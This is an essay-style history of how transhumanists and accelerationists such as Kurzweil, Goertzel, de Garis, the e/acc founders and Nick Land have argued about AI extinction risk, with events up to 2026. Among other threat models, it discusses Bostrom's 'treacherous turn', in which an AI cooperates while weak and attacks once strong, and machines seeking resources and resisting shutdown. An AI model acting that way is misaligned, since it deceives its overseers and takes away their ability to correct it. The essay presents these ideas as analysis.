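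Kurzweil was less libertarian about other dangers than his reputation suggests. He told Congress to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defences, mostly against biological attack, and expected that governments would sometimes have good reason to monitor software running in people's brains. He also wanted medicines approved faster and endorsed More's Proactionary Principle.

For AI, he relied mainly on the market. He argued that if developers advance in small steps and customers must accept each one, AI will come to embody widely shared values. He also wanted society to encourage tolerance and respect for knowledge so that its machines would absorb them. He acknowledged that this was vague.

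Markets punish products that harm their buyers, but a product's success shows only that customers like the present version. An AI could please them until it was powerful enough to do something else. Selection by customers is also trial and error, and Kurzweil had written earlier in the same chapter that people cannot rely on trial and error for existential risks.

Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, was puzzled that Kurzweil described biological and nanotechnological disasters in detail but treated AI so briefly. He thought AI needed public regulation, as nuclear weapons did. He noted that Kurzweil and Joy had just jointly argued in the *New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, so Kurzweil did accept restrictions where he thought the danger was clear. Hibbard also replied that a superintelligence need not get around its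 safeguards if its designers gave it no wish to. Most work on AI safety relies on the same hope, though nobody has yet shown how to be sure of it.

### From the Asilomar principles to the debate of 2026

In 2017 Kurzweil took part in a conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975. The conference produced the Asilomar AI Principles, which require, among other things, that people be able to find out why an AI caused harm, and that anyone who develops superintelligence do so for the benefit of all humanity. Kurzweil later praised the principles and said he had been actively involved in writing them.

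Kurzweil did not sign *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) wrote that the "more powerful than GPT-4" criterion was "too vague to be practical", that those who paused might fall far behind those who did not, and that AI was too valuable in medicine, energy and other fields to pause. He thought a more tailored approach could meet the signatories' concerns, but did not describe one.

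The first objection is consistent with his 2005 condition that a moratorium be well defined, since the letter did not specify how to measure power. The second applies more to a voluntary pause than to one that governments verify and enforce. Koetsier noted in *Ray Kurzweil says no to AI research pause* that Kurzweil was then a director of engineering at Google, so he had a professional interest in the answer. He had also been making much the same case since his reply to Joy in 2000.

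His next book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, appeared in 2024. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, adapted from the book, Kurzweil (2024) showed more interest in technical safety than he had in 2005. He saw promise in "eliciting latent knowledge", research that aims to make an AI report everything relevant it knows instead of what it thinks people want to hear. He worried that an arms race would lead countries to neglect precautions, and welcomed the European Union's AI Act and the declaration on AI safety that 28 countries had signed at Bletchley Park in Britain. He still thought that any fundamental AI capability would be very hard to restrict and that better human institutions were the most important protection.

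Kurzweil repeated the market argument in almost the same words, but now introduced it as "one hopeful argument". In 2005 he had believed that an open market would provide the best environment for AI to acquire human values. He called himself "cautiously optimistic", partly because humanity had avoided the nuclear war that most people around him expected when he was growing up. That is some evidence that people can restrain themselves, but Vinge had noted in their 2002 chat that history's good record may be luck, since only survivors can look back on it.

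In January 2026 a short interview with Kurzweil introduced an online debate between Yudkowsky and several Extropian veterans. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he said that people will come to treat AI as conscious whether or not scientists prove that it is. The article's author, a committed transhumanist, found this encouraging. But people could be wrong about whether AI is conscious. If they regard AIs as persons, they may also be more reluctant to switch off a dangerous one.

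### Whether merging removes the danger

Kurzweil's deepest reason for optimism has barely changed in more than twenty years. He expects people to put computing devices into their brains and gradually become the superintelligence themselves. He wrote in 2005 that AI will then reflect human values "because it will be us". If he is right, people will not face a rival species that they need to control.

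Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029, but in 2024 he expected people to start connecting their brains to computers only in the 2030s, and to do most of their thinking outside biology by the end of that decade. By his own dates, machines at least as capable as people would therefore exist for some years before many people had merged with machines, and they would have to be safe for some reason other than merger. Some developers might also keep building separate AIs afterwards, if only because those would not be limited by the size of a skull.

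Merging might not preserve human values for long either. Kurzweil expects the artificial part of a mind to grow exponentially while the biological part stays the same. If the two start out equal and the artificial part doubles every year, the biological part makes up about a thousandth of the whole after ten years. The person's goals would then depend mostly on the machinery, so its designers would still need to know how to give it good goals. In 2024, Kurzweil asked where human decisions would be made once thought was largely nonbiological, but did not answer.

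Hibbard accepted for the sake of argument that AI would be "us" and asked, "But which of us?" He expected the rich and powerful to enhance themselves first, and thought the gap in intelligence between people might grow wider than the present gap between people and their pets. Vinge expressed a similar worry in 2002, saying that people carry so much evolutionary baggage that he was not sure whom to trust as the first "god like" human.

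Kurzweil predicted that superintelligences would act as "transcendent servants" to people who choose not to merge with machines, and would need only a trivial part of their capacity to meet all of those people's needs. When the chat's host, the science-fiction editor Gardner Dozois, asked why superintelligences should bother, Kurzweil said they would value their heritage, "for a while anyway".

Merging could still help, because people who thought faster would be better at noticing what their machines were doing, and enhancing an existing human mind would at least start with human values, which nobody knows how to write from scratch. Like More's remedy of 2000, these advantages depend on enhancement keeping up with AI. In the debate of January 2026, Yudkowsky was still sceptical that enhancement would make people safe.

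## AGI builders who reject AI doom, 2005 to 2026

Kurzweil is best known for forecasting AGI, but other transhumanists have spent their careers trying to build it. Ben Goertzel, the most prominent of them, accepts that AGI could wipe people out but thinks the danger is too uncertain to justify stopping. Hugo de Garis thought AGI might well end in catastrophe but kept building artificial brains. The two men knew each other well and, according to Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, edited the first special issue on artificial brains in an academic journal.

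### De Garis's war over AI

De Garis, an Australian-born computer scientist, called godlike machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), which he wrote in May 1989, he expected them to become the main issue in world politics. The Extropians heard about his ideas in August 1997, when Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, told the list about an interview in *Wired*. By then de Garis was calling the people who would want to build artilects "Cosmists" and those who would want to prevent it "Terrans".

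*The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2005) predicts a war late this century that will kill billions of people. Cosmists, who want to build artilects (machines far more intelligent than humans), will fight Terrans, who want to stop them. A third group, the Cyborgs, will want to become artilects by adding machinery to their own brains. Terrans will treat them as enemies too, because a brain that is almost all machinery will seem as alien as an artilect.

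De Garis used arithmetic to justify the word "godlike". The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections that carry at most 10 bits a second, so it processes about 10¹⁶ bits a second. He estimated that a machine the size of an asteroid, with one bit on every atom, could process 10⁵² bits a second, a trillion trillion trillion times as many. He knew that speed alone did not make a machine intelligent, because the supercomputers of the day were already close to his figure for the brain and were not intelligent by human standards.

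De Garis expected the dispute to worsen as household robots grew smarter each year. Political parties would form, and then people would assassinate the heads of AI companies and burn robot factories. Terrans would have to strike before anyone finished an artilect, and would accept killing millions of Cosmists to save billions of other people. Cosmists would anticipate this and arm themselves. He estimated that billions would die by extrapolating from a graph of war deaths from the Napoleonic Wars to the two world wars, which is very little evidence for such a large number.

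De Garis correctly predicted some of the arguments. Opponents of a pause say that neither the United States nor China can let the other get ahead, and supporters say that the builders are risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. But he expected the two sides to agree about the danger and differ over whether to accept it. He used to ask his audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction, and they usually split about evenly. Opponents and supporters of a pause mostly disagree about how large the risk is.

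He also assumed that people who feared extinction would want to keep the human species as it is. Yudkowsky wants a ban on superintelligence but still hopes for a posthuman future, so he fits neither camp. The people who want a ban have mostly asked governments for laws and treaties. The nearest thing to a Terran first strike is Yudkowsky's proposal, in a 2023 *Time* article, that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban.

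### The Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea"

Goertzel first argued about AI doom with colleagues. Goertzel (2025), in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, recalled that Yudkowsky visited his company Webmind in New York in 2000 to persuade it to slow down, or at least to think hard about safety, and also showed him Flare, the language Yudkowsky was designing for his own AGI. In 2008 the Singularity Institute and Goertzel's next company, Novamente, paid to start OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, and Goertzel became the Institute's director of research. The Institute lost interest in OpenCog after its leadership changed, but the interview *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011) still introduces him as an adviser to the Institute and chairman of Humanity+.

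In 2010 Goertzel blogged about OpenCog, and admirers of the Singularity Institute filled the comments with hopes that OpenCog would fail. One wrote that going ahead with an AGI without being certain it was safe amounted to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel replied with the essay "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea", which also appears on IEET's website. The Scary Idea is the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably cause human extinction.

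Goertzel said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for this, so he put one together himself. It has four premises:

| Premise | Goertzel's answer in 2010 |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people | Plausible, though great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds |
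| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon lose them | Human values have always changed and are fairly robust |
| An AGI that becomes intelligent enough will probably improve itself too fast for anyone to stop, in a "hard takeoff" | Possible, but very unlikely until an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and progress to that point will be gradual |
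| A hard takeoff from an AGI without proof of safety will very probably produce one that does not respect people's right to exist | Unknown, since it depends on features that experiments with early AGIs will reveal |

Goertzel also had a better answer to the premise about random minds, which he said he had been giving the Institute's supporters for years. In his published dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel discussed a class he taught at Rutgers University in 2010. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute told the students that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of Friendliness would almost surely destroy humanity, and she used the argument about random minds to support this. Goertzel objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to start with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human design, then raise the AGI with care. By his account, Salamon fell back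 on saying that the risk was not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

Goertzel was right that this argument does not establish near-certain doom. But designers can choose a mind only as precisely as they understand what they are building. If they come close to human values but miss, the outcome depends on how fragile those values are, that is, on whether close is good enough.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm used evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that people's values are complex and very hard to specify. Goertzel agreed, and concluded that people should teach their values to an AGI instead of writing them down. His evidence that values are robust is weaker. Human values have changed a great deal over history, but the people who held them always needed food, air and one another, so that history is little guide to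 a mind that needs none of these.

His answer about hard takeoffs depends on people noticing when an AGI has reached the human level. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the model's results with tests researchers had proposed over the years. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. The Society pointed out that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. People may therefore still be arguing about whether a machine has reached the human level when it begins to improve itself.

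### Possible, probable and provable

Goertzel mainly complained that the Institute's members slid from saying extinction was possible to saying it was almost certain. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a hard takeoff, a 50% chance that the resulting AGI is indifferent to people, and a 50% chance that an indifferent AGI destroys them. The chance of all three is 12.5%, but it rises to 73% if each step is given a 90% chance. Goertzel had good reason to reject confident predictions of doom, but a 12.5% chance of extinction would still be an extraordinary risk for one project to impose on everyone else.

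He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about computation applies to a real machine only if current physics is right, and nobody knows how to turn "safe" into a precise mathematical goal. He expected any AGI that ran on affordable computers to be partly unpredictable. His own design, GOLEM, might come close to provable safety but would need far too much computing power to build. In May 2024 Goertzel went further in a post titled "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept". If he is right that no proof is possible, one could equally conclude that nobody should build superintelligence.

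In the dialogue, Goertzel asked the Institute to give up the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser made that admission in March 2012, saying that the idea was a common view at the Institute but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He promised to write up whatever he still believed after working through the argument. The admission was to his credit, and it means that Goertzel's complaint was fair when he made it.

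In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), the two men disagreed about whether a superintelligence could have a stupid goal, such as turning every molecule in the universe into a picture of Mickey Mouse. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any goal. Goertzel thought this theoretical possibility hardly mattered. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" that intelligence and goals are closely linked in practice, so a superintelligence would drift away from stupid goals as it dealt with the world.

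Muehlhauser could not see why a machine's goal would drift. He argued that a machine that planned to make Mickey Mouse pictures would expect fewer of them if it changed its goal, so it would have a reason not to. For similar reasons, machines with many kinds of goals would seek resources and resist people who tried to switch them off. Goertzel thought this followed only if the machines had gone through something like natural selection. Muehlhauser replied that planning was enough. I think he had the better argument, since a machine that plans can work out that money or electricity would be useful even if it had no ancestors that competed for them. But neither man could say how many of the machines people build would behave like this.

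Goertzel gave calculating the digits of pi as an example of a goal too simple for a superintelligence. One reader pointed out that people have happily spent their lives on pi even though they had many other things they could do.

In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) tended to agree that an AGI with human-friendly goals would eventually lose them if it could modify itself freely. He partly agreed that its new goals would have little in common with human values. He disagreed mainly with the conclusion that this would probably end the human race. Advanced AGIs might, for example, go elsewhere and leave people alone. He said nobody could know, any more than ants can predict what a human civilisation will do to their colonies.

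That answer is honest, but it makes the benefit of good parenting less clear. If an AGI is likely to outgrow its first goals, people's survival depends on its later ones.

### Raising an AGI

Goertzel's alternative to proof was to build weak AGIs first. In 2010 he suggested artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video-game characters. Researchers would study how these behaved and use the results to develop a theory of AGI ethics. Humanity would then decide together whether to create a superintelligence, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to stop AGI and other technologies from going wrong.

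Goertzel and Pitt worked this out in more detail in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They did not think anyone could guarantee a Friendly AGI, so they looked for ways to improve the odds. They wanted to develop AGI soon, before computing became so cheap and powerful that less careful people could build it by brute force. They also recommended keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved.

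The plan for OpenCog was to have human players teach an AI character in a virtual world. The character would start with a wish for the teacher's approval. It would store each episode, including what it did and how the teacher responded, and use these memories to judge similar situations. It would also watch how the teacher treated other people, so teachers would have to follow their own rules to avoid contradicting what they taught. The AI would have to learn to share before it was taught about justice in the abstract.

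This is a sensible way to teach an AI what people approve of. It is harder to tell whether an AI that wants approval cares about people or has only learned to please them. Bostrom called the dangerous version of this a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. Goertzel answered in 2015 that researchers could look for such turns in AIs below the human level. They could learn something that way, but an AI that behaves well only because it is weak will pass any test it is given while it is weak.

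### The pause letter and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Goertzel and Pitt argued in 2012 that governments could not stop AGI. Much as More had argued against Joy, they thought a ban would be hard to enforce and might leave AGI to the least careful countries. They added that no law could separate AGI from ordinary AI, since experts could not agree on a test. But a law could limit the computing power used for training without defining AGI, though more efficient methods would gradually make the limit less effective.

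Goertzel opposed the pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter. In an interview with Agence France-Presse that May, he said that systems like ChatGPT could not become human-level AGI because they could not reason through many steps or invent things far outside their training data. He thought that banning them for spreading misinformation made no more sense than banning the internet. His opposition to the pause was consistent with the plan in his 2010 essay, since he did not regard these systems as early AGIs. But he had also written in that essay that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress. If he was right about that, it is hard to see how people could choose a pause later.

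His reply to Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025 repeated much of the 2010 essay. He still thought extinction was possible, but that they had leapt from there to near-certainty. He argued that they treated intelligence as pure optimisation, whereas real minds develop through experience and relationships, and that a machine with a very broad understanding of the universe would be unlikely to pursue one narrow goal. He cited mammals, which are generally more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and language models, whose behaviour people can influence by training.

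Neither example supports his argument much. Mammals care for their young because evolution favoured parents who did, and people, the most intelligent mammals, keep billions of other animals in factory farms. Goertzel and Pitt had themselves reported de Garis's argument that superintelligences might treat people as people treat less intelligent creatures. And if training determines how a language model behaves, different training could give an equally capable model different values, which is close to the orthogonality thesis.

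Goertzel accused Yudkowsky and Soares of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader objected in the comments that their claim concerns superintelligence built with anything like current technologies. Goertzel expects AGI by about 2029, perhaps sooner, but not from larger language models alone. His own system, Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog, has a different design, which he hopes will let it reflect on itself and act morally. But the book's warning also covers anything based on present understanding, so Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably not exempt Hyperon.

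### The case for many owners

Goertzel wants thousands or millions of people to contribute to AGI and govern it. He argues that a system with so many owners is less likely to serve one company's profits or one army's victory. In 2012 he and Pitt compared this with open-source software, where many readers find more errors than a small team does. They were suspicious of self-appointed elites, "even if they are genuine saints", and pointed out that secrecy often fails because someone takes over the group or a member defects.

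Decentralisation is a good defence against tyranny, since a would-be dictator would face rivals with similar machines, but a poor one against accidents that a single owner can cause. Suppose each owner of a powerful AGI has a 1% chance per year of a mistake that kills everyone, and the mistakes are independent. With a hundred owners, the total risk is about 63% per year. Many people reading the code might well find errors and so lower each owner's risk, but they would have to lower it a hundredfold just to make up for the extra owners.

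Open publication also means nobody can recall a dangerous system once people have copied it. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that terrorists might adapt an open-source AGI. They took some comfort in how seldom terrorists turn public knowledge into working technology, but an AGI could supply the skills they lack. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, later tried to keep the benefits of decentralisation by prioritising defensive technologies.

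Goertzel had a partial answer. He and Pitt proposed a community of AGIs that support one another, and he expected advanced AGIs to partly merge instead of competing. But in 2015 he also wrote that if powerful AGIs did compete, the winners would probably be those willing to create stronger successors without caring whether those successors kept their goals. That would be bad for human values, and competition is more likely when AGIs have many independent owners. The AGI Nanny could stop such a race, but it would be extremely centralised.

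### SingularityNET and the ASI Alliance

Goertzel has tried to put decentralisation into practice. In 2017 he founded SingularityNET, a marketplace where people can buy and sell AI services using a cryptocurrency. In March 2024 it joined two similar projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, which aimed to combine their tokens into one.

The alliance soon had trouble governing itself. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reported that Ocean left in October 2025, "effective immediately". According to Forkast, Ocean said that Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert a treasury owned by an independent body, and that the alliance was slow and cared more about show than products. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET disputed this. Unchained reported allegations that Ocean had dumped about $120 million of Fetch.ai's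 tokens.

The quarrel over money shows a weakness of voluntary alliances: a member that dislikes a decision can leave. If the decision had been to shut down a dangerous AGI, a member that left with a copy could have kept running it. The quarrel does not show, however, that people cannot govern AGI together.

The remaining members have released a platform for AI agents, a family of language models, a service that rents out computing power and a blockchain, according to *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)*, Datawallet's guide for cryptocurrency investors. Forkast reports that Fetch.ai claimed up to three million agents, but that an independent audit in early 2026 gave a much more modest impression. These are ordinary commercial products and not yet evidence that decentralised AGI works.

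There is even less evidence for Hyperon. In his 2025 reply, Goertzel described what his team was trying to build but gave no results to show that Hyperon was more reflective or more moral than other AIs. In 2024 he also started a conference series on Beneficial General Intelligence, which can persuade people but has no power to make them stop building AGI. He announced a second meeting, in Istanbul, for the autumn of 2025, and said attendees would discuss how to nudge AGI in good directions.

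Goertzel's companies stand to gain if investors and governments accept his case for decentralisation. He did not invent the argument to sell tokens, because he was already arguing for openness in 2012, five years before SingularityNET. But he was also running an AGI company then, and accepting the Scary Idea would have meant giving up his life's work. He said that year that he would give it up if someone gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

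### Voss and Legg

Peter Voss, who founded the AGI company Adaptive AI in 2001 and later Aigo, has reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. Like Goertzel, he has a commercial interest in being right. He thinks that greater intelligence generally improves moral judgement, and that an AGI will not want to dominate people unless someone gives it that desire. Muehlhauser's point about resources is a fair reply, because a machine with no desire for power may still need it to achieve something else.

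In his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel contrasted his own decades of building AGI with Yudkowsky's decades of warning about it. Such experience is relevant, but builders who have it disagree about the danger. Shane Legg worked for both Goertzel and Voss, and suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he called AI the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. He put the chance of human extinction within a year or so of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he did not think anyone had a good estimate.

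## Effective accelerationism since 2022 and its two possible ancestors

Goertzel knew the Extropians at first hand. Guillaume Verdon, the best-known founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), was a small child when they were most active, and he found his allies on Twitter. The 1990s thinker he and his co-author cited was the British philosopher Nick Land, who expected capitalism and its machines to leave humanity behind. In 2024 More argued that e/acc also has unacknowledged Extropian roots. The documents contain more evidence of Land's influence than of the Extropians', although most e/acc supporters' hopes are much closer to More's.

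### Late-night calls and a manifesto

Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, traces e/acc to the early days of the Covid pandemic, when a handful of people, many of them employees of large technology companies, began holding late-night voice discussions on Twitter. They used pseudonyms to complain without getting in trouble at work. Verdon, one of them, posted as Beff Jezos, a play on Jeff Bezos. He later recalled that the engineers behind e/acc had felt "crushed by top-down bureaucracy", and that he had wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes". The public had turned against their industry after the 2016 American election, and he thought many of his colleagues had come to hate themselves for what they built.

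In May 2022 four pseudonymous authors launched effective accelerationism in an online newsletter, and Verdon announced it on Twitter, which he has admitted was partly a joke. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good and includes many supporters of AI safety. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), a list of short points published on 10 July, is still the fullest statement of the founders' reasoning.

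The investor Marc Andreessen gave these ideas a much larger audience. On 16 October 2023 he posted the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on his firm's website, and Fortune (2023) counted 113 uses of "We believe" in its 5,200 words. Andreessen called AI a "philosopher's stone" that could cure illnesses and stop pandemics, and named sustainability, tech ethics and trust-and-safety work among the enemies of progress. According to a reference page on the manifesto, its fifteen parts include "The Techno-Capital Machine" and "Becoming Technological Supermen". The last part is a list of 56 "patron saints".

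In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Verdon, against his will. Verdon is a theoretical physicist who, according to Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, led work on quantum deep learning at Google's experimental laboratory, Google X. When the article appeared, he was running Extropic, a start-up that designs AI hardware and had raised $14.1 million. Like Andreessen, he therefore has a commercial interest in faster AI development.

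### Markets as a form of intelligence

Verdon and Bayeslord begin with physics, claiming that the universe favours whatever captures and uses more energy. Their politics does not depend on this as much as they suggest. The *Notes* describe companies and states as "meta-organisms", wholes made up of many people. In a market, companies compete for money, which flows to those that use it in ways other people will pay for. Nobody has to understand the whole system for it to discover what people want and how to supply it. Verdon and Bayeslord conclude that capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, so a government that tries to direct it puts a weaker intelligence in charge of a stronger one.

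They give several reasons why planners fail. Planners see only part of what is going on, and information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy. One corrupt person at the top can do great damage. They also argue that even a government that could see everything would have to rely on models that people can understand, and that an economy is far too complicated for such models. This last argument gives them no reason to object to planning by a superintelligence, which would not need to limit itself to models that people understand.

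The authors also appeal to a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. It holds that natural selection raises the average fitness of a population at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness, meaning how widely its members differ in fitness. The same arithmetic applies to companies. If ten companies of equal size all grow by 5% a year, their total output also grows by 5% a year. If five of them grow by 10% and the other five stand still, the total still grows by 5% in the first year, but the growing companies make up more and more of it. After ten years the total grows by about 7% a year, and after twenty by about 9%. Selection also reduces the differences it depends on, so someone has to keep trying new things. The authors therefore want "freedom to experiment" and oppose regulation that makes everyone do the same.

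The arithmetic is right, but by its standard anything that spreads is fit, including a cigarette company that outgrows its rivals. The example also assumes that a failed experiment removes only the company that tried it. The same assumption made More's trust in trial and error unsafe for a technology that could kill everyone.

Verdon applies the same reasoning to charity. He advised people to invest in start-ups instead of giving money away because a charity is not a "self-sustaining/growing organism like a corporation". Mother Jones (2024) described e/acc supporters as wanting technology, above all AI, to advance without impediments. Andreessen, whose firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, goes nearly as far as Verdon, and Mother Jones quotes him as arguing that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". But companies in a market have little reason to supply medicine to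 people who cannot pay for it.

The founders make their most radical claim in the *Notes*, where they write that e/acc, unlike transhumanism, has "no particular allegiance" to biology as the basis of life and intelligence. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and thinks consciousness must move into machines to reach the stars. He and Bayeslord compare loyalty to the human form to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

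"Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" claims that "zombies", machines that are intelligent but feel nothing, would lose out in competition with conscious minds. It gives no evidence that feeling anything helps a machine compete. If it does not help, selection could just as easily fill the galaxy with efficient machines that feel nothing.

Andreessen does not share their view. He writes in the manifesto that the techno-capital machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is" and that it works for us. The founders do not oppose all work on safety, either. Bayeslord has said that he values making AI reliable, but wants "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

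### Allies in government and the pacing dispute

In the movement's early days, an informal Twitter poll of e/acc supporters split roughly evenly between left and right, according to The New Atlantis. By the 2024 election, its more prominent allies had sided with Donald Trump. *The no-human future* (2026), an Aeon essay on accelerationism, describes how technology figures close to e/acc supported him with donations and a constant supply of memes. In office, Trump announced the Stargate Project, in which OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX planned to put up to $500 billion into AI by 2029. The plan is fast, but it fits less clearly with the competitive marketplace described in the Notes, since so much money in one venture leaves less room for companies that would try something different.

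Some people who also wanted growth thought the movement was harming its own cause. Fortune (2023) quoted Ezra Klein, a columnist who advocates building more housing and clean energy, as calling this kind of futurism "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice". He expected its contempt for the rest of society to turn people against growth.

In 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories began asking for slower AI development. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Amodei (2026) outlined a law for the most advanced laboratories in *We Must Pace the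 Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture". The phrase means that an industry controls its own regulation and uses it to keep out competitors. Critics had already suspected OpenAI of this in 2023, so Sacks could have got the idea without e/acc.

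The suspicion is reasonable in general. Testing costs of $20 million a year would be minor for a leading laboratory but would have consumed everything Extropic had raised by the end of 2023. But Amodei's rules are for frontier laboratories, so a company of Extropic's size would be exempt until it caught up. The waiting period would hurt the leaders most. A rule can also benefit the people who propose it and still prevent a catastrophe, so their motives do not determine whether the rule is good.

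The dispute fits poorly with e/acc's view of builders as heroes. Verdon blamed managers, regulators and safety advocates for holding builders back, but by late 2026 several of the people responsible for the world's most capable systems wanted to be held back a little and expected the same of their competitors.

### Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit

Land (born 1962) taught philosophy at the University of Warwick, where he and the "cyberfeminist" Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (Ccru) in 1995. Its members mixed French philosophy with science fiction, electronic music and the occult, and used a lot of amphetamine. Land resigned in the late 1990s and had a breakdown. He later moved to Shanghai and became a leading writer of the neo-reactionary right, whose members want to replace democracy with something closer to monarchy or corporate rule.

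Around 1988 Land hoped for a revolution against capitalism. According to *The no-human future*, he wanted above all to attack the human habit of treating the universe as if it revolved around people, and by 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do this better than any revolutionary. Companies that automate undersell those that do not. They spend the profits on better machines, which help design still better ones. Companies that decline to take part go out of business, so the process continues whether or not anybody wants it to. In his 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", Land imagined this process as an artificial intelligence that invades from the future and assembles itself out of human resources.

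His essay "Meltdown", from the middle of the decade, opens with the Earth falling into a "technocapital singularity". Its most famous line is "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." Land dates the stages of the process to 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010 and 2011. Each interval is half as long as the one before, so the series converges on 2012. Yudkowsky applied the same arithmetic to computers in his 2000 letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, though Land's essay is something between philosophy and fiction.

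Land did not call any of this accelerationism. The critic Benjamin Noys coined the term in 2010 for theorists who wanted to push capitalism to extremes, on the principle of "the worse the better". Left-wing writers then adopted it for a programme of using technology to get beyond capitalism. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) found that very few accelerationists of that kind remained. In *Effective Accelerationism*, Xenogothic (2023), a writer from the older scene, complained that e/acc had taken the name but dropped the revolutionary feeling, and that its leaders resented any comparison with their predecessors.

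Land eventually wrote his own introduction to the subject, *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. He argued that events had sped up so much that societies were losing the ability to decide anything, and he likened the situation to a brake failure. "Doing anything, at this point, would take too long," he wrote. In this account acceleration happens to people, whereas Verdon treats it as a cause that needs supporters.

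### Land's case against orthogonality

In blog posts written after his turn to the right, Land rejected Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that intelligence can serve almost any goal. Much as Muehlhauser did in his reply to Goertzel, Land started from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's observation that machines with very different goals would all protect themselves, seek resources and try to become more capable. Most people who worry about AI regard these aims as means to some further end, such as making paperclips.

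Land denied that there was any further end. He argued that everything animals value began as a means of surviving and reproducing, and that nature has never produced a final purpose in any other way. In his view, a machine that improves its own intelligence for its own sake will outcompete one that has to serve another goal, so over time intelligence will serve only more intelligence. According to Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a believer in orthogonality will say that someone who piles up resources for their own sake has mistaken a means for an end, whereas Land recognises no higher end that anyone could lose sight of.

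Under competition, a machine can fall far behind by diverting even a small share of its resources from growth. Suppose one machine spends everything on growth and grows by 10% a year, while another spends a little on another goal and grows by 9%. If they start out equal, the first is two and a half times as large after a century and more than 9,000 times as large after a thousand years.

A patient machine could avoid this, however. If it wanted paperclips, it could put all its resources into growth until it had beaten its rivals, and only then start making paperclips. It would grow just as fast as Land's machine and keep its goal. A machine that never had serious rivals could start making paperclips straight away. Land's argument may show how successful machines would behave during a struggle, but not what they would want afterwards.

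Land's view also offers no comfort to anyone who hopes to survive. He agrees with Yudkowsky that a superintelligence will not serve people, but regards complaining about this as a kind of vanity. In 1998 Yudkowsky was loyal to the superintelligences because he expected them to do what was right. He later gave up that expectation, which Land does not share.

### What the founders took from Land

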